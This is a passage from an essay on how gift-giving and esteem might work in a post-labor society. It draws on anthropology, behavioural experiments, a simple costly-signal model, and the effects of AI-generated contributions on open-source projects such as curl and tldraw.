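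Burning Man is encouraging for the social side of a gift economy. People work hard for strangers even when they could have stayed at home, and the organizers keep commerce out by deciding which camps may return and where they can set up. But the event has a gate, lasts about a week, and depends on income from jobs and investments elsewhere. Machines could replace that income in a post-labor town, but the town would still have to function year-round and without a gate.

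### Making little of a big ox

All the festivals so far let someone stand out, which Ju/'hoansi foragers tried to prevent. The anthropologist Richard Lee learned this in the 1960s when he bought a huge ox for a Christmas feast. For days, people told him that it was a bag of bones and that everyone would go hungry. The meat turned out to be plentiful and covered in fat, and they laughed at him. A man named Tomazo explained that they always belittled a hunter's kill to "cool his heart and make him gentle," because a young man who brings home a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief.

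Other customs supported the joking. The meat from a large animal belonged to the owner of the arrow that killed it, and hunters often used arrows they had received from somebody else. So the man who shot the animal did not necessarily share out the meat.

Gift partnerships, or *hxaro*, also spread goods around. Wiessner found that the people she interviewed in 1973–1975 had received 69 percent of their possessions from *hxaro* partners. Because so many goods kept moving on, hardly anyone could accumulate them. The gifts also showed partners that the relationship was still good. Of people's long visits to other camps, 93 percent were to partners.

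The number of partners changed with a family's needs. Young adults had about 13 on average. By the time their eldest children were old enough to marry, they had about 24, since partners helped to find husbands and wives for the children. In old age they cut back to about 12. Partners were friends as well as useful connections, and people with many partners tended to have spouses who also had many.

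People could still succeed under leveling. Wiessner found that people skilled in hunting, healing and *hxaro* had an average of 84 percent of their children living with them, compared with 31 percent for the unskilled. A good hunter could not boast or give orders, but people evidently still noticed who was skilled. The mockery mainly stopped a hunter from turning his skill into authority.

This kind of leveling needs people who know each other well and see what everyone brings home. It also helps if people can leave a would-be chief and join a partner's camp. Neighbors in the imaginary town could tease a man for his extravagant garden party, but the teasing would have little effect if his admirers were all online. *Hxaro* has since died out, so we cannot learn from it how such a custom would work among people with a secure income.

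### Legal limits on display

Governments have tried to limit status rivalry by law, as the Ju/'hoansi did by teasing. Sumptuary laws restricted what people could wear, eat or spend on ceremonies, often according to rank. Restrictions by rank protected the people at the top from competition as much as they protected everyone else from ruin.

Italian cities passed many sumptuary laws, and the Florentine writer Franco Sacchetti told a comic story about a judge who tried to enforce one. His officers stopped a woman for wearing forbidden buttons on her dress, and she replied that they were studs, because they had no buttonholes. Another woman said her ermine was the fur of a different animal, whose name nobody recognized. Lawmakers have to name the things they ban, so people competing for status can switch to something the law doesn't cover. Governments also weakened the rules by selling exemptions,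 which turned a ban into a luxury tax.

Chinese officials have tried to limit the wedding costs that burdened families in places such as Guizhou. In the 2010s Taiqian, a county in Henan province, told families to keep the bride price, the payment to a bride's family, below 60,000 yuan. Elsewhere, village committees for weddings and funerals have set limits on banquets and gifts. Officials and Communist Party members are easier to control than other people, because a lavish wedding can harm their careers. Since 2024, national court rules have made it clearer when a family can recover a bride price after a marriage fails.

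A legal cap on wedding spending could help a family that wants to spend less but fears looking poor, because the family can cite the law as its reason. Caps work best on things everybody can see, such as the number of banquet tables. Two families can still agree privately on a higher marriage payment, and they have good reason to where brides are scarce. If the cap holds, families may compete through apartments or connections instead.

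The Enga ancestor cult avoided some of these problems by requiring each man to give exactly one pig. A crowd could easily check that nobody gave more, and nobody had to feel ashamed of giving too little.

### Many ways to be somebody

A community can also reduce rivalry by giving people more than one thing to be good at. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that people judge themselves by comparison with others, and suggested that a society with many kinds of achievement would leave fewer people feeling inferior. Someone who sings badly might be the best gardener on the street. This can work without officials setting limits, as long as each group has enough people who care about what its members do.

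In Zinacantán, a man could build a reputation through the festival sponsorships called cargos, through healing or through civil government, which Cancian counted as separate parts of public life. In Escalerita, by contrast, the sponsorships lost much of their appeal when the civil offices tied to them declined.

Competitions for prestige stay separate only while success in one is hard to convert into success in another. Money and large audiences carry over easily. A common measure also tempts people to compare, as it did the Enga when a new counting system let them settle who the biggest man was. A town could decide not to rank its singers against its gardeners, but any resident could ask a machine to do it.

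## When does giving earn esteem?

A gift earns esteem partly because other people could not have given it, or would not have wanted to. Guests would learn little about a host from a feast that any household could sponsor. The theory of costly signals makes this idea precise.

The usual example is the peacock's tail. In *Nice Guys Finish First*, a psychology thesis on competitive generosity, Hardy (2007) explains that the tail is hard to grow and makes the bird easy for predators to catch, so only a peacock in good condition can grow one and survive. Her human examples include a Melanesian people who served turtle meat to guests after a relative's death. Hunting turtles was dangerous and slow, so the meat showed how capable the men of the family were.

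### The smallest gift that tells people anything

Suppose esteem is worth $V$ to anyone who receives it. A gift of size $s$ costs an able giver $a \cdot s$ and a less able one $b \cdot s$, where $a$ is smaller than $b$. The audience sees the gift but not what it cost the giver. An able person gives if the gift costs no more than the esteem is worth, so $s$ can be at most $V/a$. A less able person stays out if the gift would cost at least as much as the esteem is worth, so $s$ must be at least $V/b$. (This assumes that someone who would only break even doesn't bother.) Only the able give when

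$$\frac{V}{b} \le s \le \frac{V}{a}.$$

Suppose esteem is worth $V=10$, and each unit given costs an able person $a=2$ and a less able person $b=5$. If a gift of 1 earned esteem, everyone would give it, since it would cost even a less able person only 5, and it wouldn't show who is able. A gift of 2 would cost a less able person 10, which cancels the benefit, but an able person only 4. So 2 is the smallest gift that reveals who is able.

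If machines cut the costs to $a=0.10$ and $b=0.12$, a gift of 2 costs everyone almost nothing. To deter the less able, a gift must now reach $10/0.12$, or about 83, which costs the able giver about 8.3. The able giver therefore bears twice the cost as before to stand out, even though gifts have become much easier to make.

The general formula shows why. The smallest telling gift is $V/b$, and each unit costs the able giver $a$, so the total cost is

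$$a \cdot \frac{V}{b} = V \cdot \frac{a}{b}.$$

Whether giving earns esteem depends on the ratio between the two givers' costs per unit given, which doesn't change when both costs fall by the same proportion. In the middle row below, both fall by nine-tenths. The gift becomes ten times as large, but the giver's total cost stays the same.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Smallest telling gift | Cost to able giver | Esteem left after cost |
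|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Both costs fall equally | 0.20 | 0.50 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Machines nearly equalize costs | 0.10 | 0.12 | 83 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

As $a$ approaches $b$, the able giver's cost approaches $V$, the full value of the esteem. If $a$ equals $b$, anyone can match any gift, so the audience learns nothing from one.

People could respond by giving much larger presents. They could also switch to something that machines do not equalize, such as time, much as Melpa men switched to cash once pearl shells had become common. In the imaginary town, anyone could send a neighbor eighty excellent casseroles. Spending an afternoon with him would take everyone the same number of hours, but people who liked him would mind less. The afternoon would reveal affection, though it would no longer reveal wealth or skill.

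This simple model has only two kinds of people and treats the value of esteem as fixed, although high standing is worth less if many people have it. It also gives only the smallest gift that would separate the givers. Any gift between 2 and 5 would do so in the original example, and the formula doesn't explain why a host would give more than 2. Rivalry between two able givers might explain it, since each would want to look better than the other.

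### Giving while others watch

Hardy's thesis reports nine studies, the first three of which she had published in 2006 with her supervisor, Mark Van Vugt. In one, 66 high school students played in groups of three. Each student received 100 pence and chose how much to keep and how much to put into a group fund, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally, so a giver got back two-thirds of a penny for each penny contributed. Each player earned the most by keeping everything, but if all three did so, they would end up with 100 pence each instead of the 200 they would get if they all gave everything.

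After the first round, half the groups received a sheet showing what each member had given. Their average contribution then rose from 59 to 68 pence, while in the other groups it stayed at 57. Publicity may not be the only reason for the rise, since the sheet also showed members how much was normal to give.

In the groups with the sheet, bigger givers received higher ratings for status, and the group chose its biggest giver as leader 82 percent of the time. In the other groups the figure was 36 percent, close to chance. Across all the groups, the biggest givers earned less than the others, 146 pence against 166. The other players did not like them any better, so their higher status was not just a result of general warmth.

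Another experiment separated the size of a gift from the sacrifice behind it. Hardy had 37 university students watch a game between four players, who were actually simulated by a computer. Two players had £10 and two had £5, and in each pair one gave £5 and the other gave £1. The students ranked the player who gave £5 out of £5 highest, ahead of the one who gave £5 out of £10. Each student then had £5 to share with one of the players. On average, they gave £2.13 to the player who had given everything and £1.52 to the one who had given half. The players who had given £1 received 77 pence if they had started with £5 and 29 pence if they had started with £10.

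The same £5 therefore earned more esteem when giving it was a greater sacrifice. If everyone in the town received the same income, the neighbors could easily judge what share of it someone had given away. But if that income was far more than anyone needed, giving away even a large share might not be much of a sacrifice.

Machines would also make most gifts unnecessary. Costly signaling theory suggests that an unnecessary gift can still impress people. Hardy describes another possible reason for honoring generous people, which is to keep them in the group and go on benefiting from them. If so, a useless gift ought to earn less esteem.

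She tested useless gifts with 86 students, who each believed that two other people had already put 155 pence into their group's fund. Some of the students knew that the group had needed only 150 pence to earn a bonus for everyone, so anything they added would be wasted. They gave an average of 21 pence when they expected their contribution to stay private, and 53 pence when they expected the group to see it. Other students knew that the group still needed 45 pence. They gave 62 pence in private and 69 in public, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (The thesis prints identical figures for how visible people felt in this experiment and in the one with high school students, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

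In a further experiment, some groups had a target of 350 pence, which three people with 100 pence each could not reach. People again gave much more when others would see it, 45 pence compared with 13. The biggest givers also gained more status in these groups, where their money was wasted, than in groups with a reachable target. Hardy argues that someone who contributes to a reachable target may just want the bonus, but that this selfish motive cannot explain a wasted contribution.

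The town would be in much the same position as the group that had already reached its target. These results suggest that residents would keep contributing to things that machines already provided, as long as someone was watching, and that much of their effort could be wasted. Hardy warned that people who give for reputation can be persuaded to support worthless causes.

The stakes in all of these experiments were tiny. In the high school, only the ten highest earners received their money, and none got more than £3. Hardy reasonably argued that participants who considered the money trivial would have given it all away, whereas many gave nothing. But a student who loses a pound does not risk debt or a son's chances of marriage, as a family in Guizhou might. The game also had only two rounds, too few to show whether the rise from 59 to 68 pence was the start of an escalation.

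One of Hardy's later experiments suggests that competition might also discourage some people from giving. Players whose status rose during a task became more generous, and players whose status fell became less generous. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a town that ranked its donors might get more from the winners and less from everyone else.

### Competing to be chosen

Esteem is more valuable when it decides who gets chosen for something. In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, Barclay (2007) describes an experiment he ran with Robb Willer. Two people could each give up to 10 dollars, and the experimenters doubled the total and split it equally between them. A third person then played with one of the two. In some versions, chance decided which one, whether or not the third person knew what each had given. In another, the third person knew what each had given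 and chose between them.

People gave more when a third person could choose among them than when that person only knew what they had given. The most generous people were chosen most often. But Barclay found that observers became more skeptical of generosity when there was more to gain from faking it. This could be a problem in a society where esteem is one of the few things left to win, since everyone would have reason to look generous and to doubt other people's generosity.

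*Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024) cites an experiment in which eight-year-olds shared more when it might get them picked for another game, while five-year-olds did not. It also cites a study of online fundraising in which men were more likely to give to attractive women after other men had done so. In the paper's own experiment, chimpanzees competing for a partner tended to raise their offers of grapes as a session went on. But they started with lower offers than chimpanzees without a rival, and offered no more in total.

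A later experiment with human players, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (2022), did not reproduce the extra generosity. People spent about as much when others could only observe them as when others could also choose them. The results may differ because the person chosen in Barclay's experiment immediately got new money to play with, whereas in the later one the partner could decide to send them nothing.

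If that explanation is right, people compete to give only if being chosen as a partner gets them something worth having. In the town, nobody would need a generous ally to eat. People would have less reason to compete for partners who offered only material help, but they would still want to be chosen as a spouse, a friend or the singer in a band.

The traits people look for in a partner could change too. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, had people choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. When two partners were equally fair, people usually preferred the richer one. But they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when the partners' wealth was liable to change. So people pay close attention to a partner's willingness to share even when they can gain from the partner's wealth,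 and that willingness would still vary between people if machines made everyone equally rich.

In all but the smallest communities, most people would have to rely on gossip to learn who was generous. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (2021) reports an experiment in which players alternated between contributing to a common fund and exchanging messages about other players. They cooperated more when they could be chosen as partners, and cooperators sent more honest messages than those who gave little. That honesty is encouraging, because people who compete for partners also have a motive to lie about their rivals.

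In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, the researcher Livingston explains that giving to the group raises a person's prestige but lowers their dominance, because it makes them look less tough. He thinks generous people often do finish last in competitive situations. Hardy's students chose the biggest giver to lead a group that was trying to earn money together, but they might have chosen differently if the job had been to fight another group.

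### When people refuse a generous gift

People do not always welcome a large gift, even when they give up nothing by accepting it. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues organized this game in 15 small-scale societies and reported the results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). The anthropologist David Tracer ran it among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea. Some people there offered more than half of the money, and receivers refused some of these generous offers as well as some of the low ones.

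The researchers explained this by the debts that large, unrequested gifts create in everyday life there. The players did not know who their partners were, so the game could not have created a real debt. They seem to have applied the everyday rule to an unfamiliar game, although some may have been confused by it.

These refusals show that a receiver can deny the giver esteem by turning a gift down. The costly signal model omits this because it assumes that a big enough gift always earns esteem. When machines push the smallest telling gift from 2 to 83, they also make it more likely that the gift will embarrass or burden the receiver, and a receiver with a secure income can refuse it without hardship. A host in the town who tried to impress people with a huge present might find that nobody would take it, which would limit escalation better than most of the laws against display.

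### Awards that cost nothing to make

Wikipedia's volunteers write an encyclopedia without pay, and most of them use pseudonyms. An editor can thank another by posting a barnstar, a small picture, on their page. Barnstars are free to make, so they are a good way to test whether esteem alone can motivate people.

In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) randomly selected 200 of the most active 1 percent of editors on the English Wikipedia, excluding those who already had a barnstar or special administrative powers. They gave barnstars to 100 of them and followed all 200 for 90 days. Median output was 60 percent higher among the editors who received barnstars. Both groups slowed down, as expected of people selected when they were very busy, but the barnstar group slowed down less. Nineteen of the 200 stopped editing altogether, and only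 five of those had received a barnstar.

Other editors then gave further barnstars to 12 people in the first group and only two in the second. Those 12 had not been doing more work than the other people with barnstars. Restivo and van de Rijt concluded that the first award had raised their prestige, which then attracted more awards. Because the first awards were given at random, some of the later esteem was due to luck. A town that replaced wages with honors could have the same problem, and its unlucky residents would have no salary either.

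Newcomers also respond to awards. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with experienced German Wikipedia editors to create an award called "Edelweiss with Star." Every month for 11 months, she screened out vandals and advertisers, then gave the award to 150 randomly chosen newcomers. The announcement mentioned that there had been more than 4,000 newcomers that month, but not that the final choice was random.

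Of the newcomers who received an award, 42 percent edited again in the following month, compared with 35 percent of those who did not. Many did more than write a thank-you note. Among recipients, 36 percent worked on articles and 19 percent took part in discussions with other editors, compared with 32 and 13 percent of the others. The overall difference shrank but lasted for a year. By the fifth quarter, 21 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the others were still active, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

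These experiments are better evidence than the laboratory games because the volunteers were doing real work and did not know they were being studied. Gallus's award also had no effect on anyone's career. But it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from status. Only about 6 percent of the winners displayed the award on their personal page. Some wrote that they were glad somebody had noticed their work, and one offered a petal of the edelweiss to the mentor who had helped with a first article. People may want to know that they have been useful even if it doesn't put them ahead of anyone.

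The edelweiss also shows how something free to copy can stay valuable. A machine could make a million copies, but only the committee could choose winners, and it chose 150 a month. Gallus thought that awards have to be rare to keep their value. A town could also limit its honors, but most residents would then receive none in any given year. If the town openly chose recipients by lottery, it could not expect the honors to mean the same thing.

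Neither experiment shows whether awards can sustain a whole society. Most of the editors presumably had other sources of income and status, and anyone who felt overlooked could stop editing. Even among the newcomers who won awards, about four-fifths had stopped by the fifth quarter. A few extra volunteers are a success for an encyclopedia, but a clinic or fire brigade that relied on honors would need people to keep turning up.

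### Letters written with AI

A thoughtful letter used to take time and attention, which people gave more willingly if they cared about the reader. AI can now write such a letter in seconds, whether or not the sender cares. This makes $a$ and $b$ nearly equal in the model. Maintainers of open-source software face a similar problem when they judge contributors by their code.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Perceived Effort in Relationship Maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine a close friend named Taylor, write to Taylor about something such as a conflict at work, and read Taylor's reply. Participants who learned that Taylor had used AI to improve the reply felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of where they stood with Taylor. People also reacted badly when Taylor had got help from another person, so at least part of the objection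 was that Taylor had not made the effort alone.

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, whether or not it did.

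Matan Rubin and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but participants who were told that a human had written theirs found them more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as one would expect if readers wanted evidence that somebody had cared about them.

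Some participants who were told that a human had replied suspected that AI had helped, and they felt less supported. This is worrying for honest letter writers, because readers who can't tell the difference may discount every letter a little. But the replies came from strangers or an imaginary friend, and people may trust a sister or an old neighbor more. They may also come to see AI help as normal, as most people now do printed birthday cards. A single reply in an online experiment can't show how years of such letters would change a friendship.

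People who want to prove they care could give something harder to delegate, such as a visit. A handwritten letter would show that the sender had spent some time on it, but they could still have copied the words from a machine.

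## What did AI do to the gift economy of open-source software?

Open-source programmers let anyone read, change and pass on their code. They have given away an enormous amount of it, and AI can now write similar code in minutes. No other gift economy has come as close to automation, because machines took over most of the work of making the gift. The programmers still had rent to pay, so we can learn more from their experience about gifts and esteem than about a whole post-labor society.

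### Reputation, fun and salaries

In *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known account of why people did this. He described hackers, meaning skilled enthusiasts, as a gift culture whose members compete for prestige by giving away time, energy and creativity. He compared their long hours to a Kwakiutl chief's potlatch. Raymond thought gift cultures arise where people have plenty of what they need to survive, and programmers had plenty of disk space and computing power. But skilled programming was still scarce, so a good program impressed people.

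These may not have been gifts in the anthropologists' sense. *Gift vs. Reputation in OSS* criticizes the use of "gift culture" for everything from the kula to almsgiving, and would limit the term to reciprocal exchange. Open source fits that definition badly, since most users never give a program's author anything. *Gift economies in the development of open source software* (2003) instead compares groups of developers to lineages, whose members help one another without expecting a direct return. Sahlins found that this kind of giving seldom reached far beyond close relatives. Developers could extend it to strangers because a copy of a program costs almost nothing and the giver keeps the original.

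The economists Lerner and Tirole put more weight on careers in *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000). They treated the wish for recognition and the hope of a better job as one incentive to show talent. This incentive should be strongest when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result is good evidence of the person's ability. Open source did well on all three, because anyone could read the code and see who had written it. Several contributors to Apache, a program for running websites, went on to jobs at companies such as IBM. AI leaves the work as visible as before, but effort now makes less difference to the result, and the result is weaker evidence of ability.

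Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 open-source developers from 287 projects in 2001 and 2002 for *Why Hackers Do What They Do*. Each could choose up to three reasons for contributing. Nearly 59 percent needed the software, 45 percent found the code intellectually stimulating to write, and 41 percent wanted to improve their skills. Only 11 percent chose their reputation among other open-source developers. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they cared about reputation, and people who did care about it put in more hours. But the link between feeling creative and hours worked was about three times as strong, so Raymond probably made too much of prestige.

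Employers also paid for much of this giving. About 40 percent of the developers either received money for their contributions or made them during office hours with a supervisor's knowledge. (Another 17 percent contributed at work without telling their supervisor.) The paid group spent about 18 hours a week on open source, and the volunteers about 12.

AI could affect each of these motives differently. Someone who needs a missing feature can have an AI agent add it to their own copy and never share it. Learning to program is less attractive if employers want fewer programmers. Fun seems less likely to be affected, since people who enjoy writing code by hand can still do it, although maintainers may no longer want the result.

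### From a first fix to running the project

Suppose Mina uses a free photo program that crashes when she opens large files. She can report the problem in a public post called an issue. Or she can copy the code, fix the bug herself, and submit a pull request, which asks the maintainers to add her change to the official version. A maintainer reviews the change, may ask for revisions, and merges it or turns it down. If it is merged, the maintainers have to look after Mina's code from then on, even if she never contributes again.

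Nobody owes Mina a reply. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) points out that an open-source license lets people change and share the software but doesn't entitle them to have anyone review their changes. Open source therefore lacks one of the three duties Mauss described, the duty to accept a gift.

If Mina keeps contributing, she learns how the program works and the maintainers learn how far they can trust her. Eventually they may let her merge other people's changes, which makes her a maintainer too. So a review is partly a gift back to the contributor. An experienced programmer spends an hour reviewing a beginner's clumsy fix that they could have written faster themselves, because the beginner may one day share the work.

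Until recently, the effort of contributing kept the number of submissions manageable. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published by GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, describes how contributors once had to join a mailing list, learn its customs and explain why their change mattered. This kept out some good people, and projects worked hard to make contributing easier. Now anyone can generate a pull request with AI in seconds, but reviewing one takes about as long as before.

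### More submissions, fewer accepted

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what happened next. (A DDoS attack overwhelms a website with requests, and "slop" is careless AI output.) They collected more than two million pull requests and issues made between 2023 and 2025 on 294 popular projects, and removed accounts labeled as bots. They then fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024, projected it through 2025, and compared the projection with the actual activity.

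| Contributors | Pull requests per week, against prediction | Share merged, against prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% (about 520 more) | −1.1% |
| Recurring | +6.9% (about 497 more) | −3.5% |
| One-time | +5.8% (about 25 more) | −18.2% |

Maintainers merged roughly two in five pull requests from one-time contributors, people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project. The model had predicted about half. The merge rate was 18.18 percent, or about nine percentage points, below the predicted path.

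About 95 percent of the increase in pull requests came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once, though many maintainers blame strangers who send one AI-written change and disappear. Some of these repeat contributors may have been sending slop in bulk, but others were probably regular developers working faster with AI. Kibana alone went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, so it could account for up to a third of the increase.

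The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because AI reached every project. The researchers could not see which submissions involved AI, and they chose the start of 2025 as the cut-off because complaints had multiplied that year. Anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's growth, would therefore look like an effect of AI. They also ran the model as if the change had come in January 2024. This test correctly showed no effect on pull requests, but it showed false effects on issues, so the study's results on issues are unreliable.

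The overall merge rate fell by less than the rate for either group, although the mix of contributors hardly changed. This is probably because the model predicted each series separately, so the smaller differences deserve little trust. The drop for one-time contributors is too big to dismiss in this way, but it may be partly due to maintainers growing suspicious and becoming quicker to reject any polished work from a stranger.

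Merge rates don't capture all of the loss. Afroz and colleagues also read discussions among people who mentor newcomers. One mentor said a contributor's code used to show what had confused the person who wrote it, but AI now hid that confusion. "And now am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?" the mentor asked.

### When the reports got better

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, had a related problem with false security reports. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by lead developer Daniel Stenberg, the project's main bounty program began paying people who found security flaws in April 2019. AI later made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. The share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty, and each report could take hours to check.

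The project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said the money gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. The project moved its reports to GitHub at the same time, which Stenberg soon called a mistake. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he announced that reports would return to the old site, HackerOne, from March 1, still without rewards.

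The bad reports then almost disappeared, but the work of handling reports remained. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports had become both more numerous and better. Ending the bounty may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. etn.se's *New problem* reports that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used projects, had noticed the same change. The AI tools had probably become much better at finding real flaws.

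Good reports were harder to handle than bad ones, because a maintainer cannot responsibly ignore a real security flaw. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg, who wrote in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, averaging more than one a day. Stenberg was working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

According to a blog post by the software company Pinggy, curl then refused all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3 because of slop. That reason is hard to reconcile with what Stenberg had been writing since March. Exhaustion from a flood of useful reports seems a better explanation.

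Afroz and colleagues' data end in December 2025, shortly before this improvement, so their results describe a period when much of what AI produced was poor. The experience at curl suggests that better AI will not solve the problem by itself, since maintainers must spend time on even excellent contributions.

### Projects that stopped taking outside code

In January 2026 Steve Ruiz announced that tldraw, the drawing software he runs, would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. He explained why in *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026). He often had an AI tool turn his hasty notes into full bug reports, and some of these reports described problems that did not exist. Strangers then had their own AI tools write fixes for the imaginary bugs. Ruiz had no objection to AI code and expected his own team to use it, but he saw no reason to have outsiders write the code when that was now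 the easy part.

His reasoning can be put roughly as a sum. Let $w$ be the time a maintainer would need to write a change, $r$ the time to review an outsider's version, and $f$ the value of perhaps gaining a future colleague. Outside code is worth accepting if

$$w + f > r.$$

Suppose a fix takes ten hours to write and two to review. Accepting it from a contributor saves the maintainer eight hours, even if the contributor never returns. If the maintainer can write the fix with an agent in half an hour, accepting the contribution takes an hour and a half longer, unless the contributor's expected future help, $f$, makes up for it. A tired maintainer can easily overlook $f$, because most contributors never become colleagues and those who do may take years.

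Ruiz's own history shows how valuable $f$ can be. He once sent code for new arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing program, without asking. The maintainers closed his request and pointed him to their rule about discussing changes first. He continued through several rounds of design, and they eventually merged a new version. Under tldraw's new policy, someone like him could still join the discussion but not supply the code.

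Robles and German use the term "stewardship communities" for projects in which a small core keeps control of the code, while everyone else reports problems, tests the software and explains what they need. The core members have their own AI agents write the changes. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, now accepts outside code only by invitation, and the web browser Ladybird has stopped accepting public pull requests.

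Outsiders who want to submit changes to Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, need a maintainer to vouch for them once, and can then submit as many as they like. Since February 2026, GitHub has let projects turn off pull requests, which are proposed changes, or restrict them to people the project already works with. It later let projects limit how many pull requests other people can submit.

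These are still exceptions. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) cites a survey that found AI policies of any kind in only 118 of 1,000 leading projects, and many of those policies allow AI. But defenses that take little work are popular. Of the 229 open-source practitioners whom Afroz and colleagues surveyed, 71 percent said they would probably reject submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them, while only 34 percent would probably bring in more people to sort through submissions.

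Newcomers used to be able to start by sending something useful, but in a closed project someone inside has to choose them first. Robles and German worry that maintainers will choose people like themselves. The maintainers are protecting their time, while the Enga leaders who silenced ordinary men were protecting their families' rank, but the effect on a talented stranger could be similar.

The damage may take years to appear. With good AI agents, two or three maintainers can keep a large program in excellent condition, and users will see no problem until a maintainer retires. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works on open source at GitHub, recommends mentoring only people who keep coming back. If one mentor trained two people every six months, and everyone trained did the same, there would be 59,049 mentors after five years. No real project grows like that, but because mentoring compounds, it matters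 a great deal to a project with three maintainers. It also depends on newcomers being able to return, which is difficult when a project is closed to outside contributions.

Anyone can still give code away. Mina can publish her own version of the photo program, and an agent can help her maintain it. But people already trust and use the official version, so having her code accepted there is much more valuable than publishing a copy on her own page. Only a limited number of people will try another photo program, however many are published.

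### Using the gift without meeting the giver

Maintainers also lose contact with users when people use their work through an AI agent. A programmer who chose a package (a ready-made piece of software) used to read its documentation, ask questions and perhaps discover that its author offered paid help. An agent can install the same package without the user learning its name. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how this affects the supply of free software. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI agent and letting it do the programming.

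In the model, developers build a package before they find out how good it is. They share it if the reward from its users is worth the work of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward can be money, reputation or a job offer. Users then choose a package and decide whether to use it directly or through an AI agent.

Let $v$ be the share of use that goes through agents. If only direct users reward the maintainer, the reward per user falls to $1-v$ of its old level. AI also makes new software cheaper to build, so maintainers could accept a somewhat lower reward. With the values that Koren and colleagues chose, the number of people developing packages holds up only if the reward stays above

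$$(1-v)^{0.1}.$$

At $v=0.7$ this is $0.3^{0.1}$, or about 0.89. Maintainers could therefore absorb a loss of about 11 percent of their reward, but they lose 70 percent. The number of shared packages also falls by 70 percent. With the same values, users' welfare in the model falls by about 36 percent, even though the tools have improved.

The best real example is Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent. This pattern matches the model's mechanism, but Tailwind is one business, and AI may not have caused the whole decline.

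The result depends heavily on the assumption that maintainers get no reward when agents use their software. If 84 percent of the reward came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants, the supply would hold up. Koren and colleagues favor another solution, in which AI companies would pay maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, much as streaming services pay musicians.

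The model also understates what AI can do for maintainers. At $v=0.7$, it makes building software only about 12 percent cheaper, an estimate based on experiments with early coding assistants far less capable than today's agents. It also holds the cost of sharing and upkeep fixed. The number of shared packages is proportional to the reward divided by that cost, so if AI cut the cost by 70 percent along with the reward, the number would not change. The title's prediction is therefore too confident, although losing most of their users' attention would still hurt maintainers.

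A secure income would replace the money that open-source authors have lost, but not the recognition. The gifts Mauss described stayed tied to their givers, but when an AI agent chooses a package, the author's name is in a file that the user never opens. That would bother authors who hoped for thanks, though perhaps not those who wrote the software for fun.

### Fewer questions, and a cap on papers

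Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, lost activity when people could ask AI instead. Koren and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared it with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25 percent lower than expected from the comparison, and it has since fallen much further. The 25 percent estimate is stronger evidence of AI's effect than the open-source figures, because it is based on a comparison with sites less exposed to ChatGPT.

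Volunteers there had almost the reverse of curl's problem, because fewer people needed their help. They were still free to contribute, and not all of them were overwhelmed with submissions. Someone who had built a reputation by explaining databases to strangers could still write an excellent answer, but only if someone asked a question.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, capped submissions in October 2026. This suggests a problem more like the one in open source. A cap can hold back good papers along with bad ones. Like Ghostty's vouching, it rations the attention of the people who check submissions without adding to it.

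### Can esteem move to judgment and upkeep?

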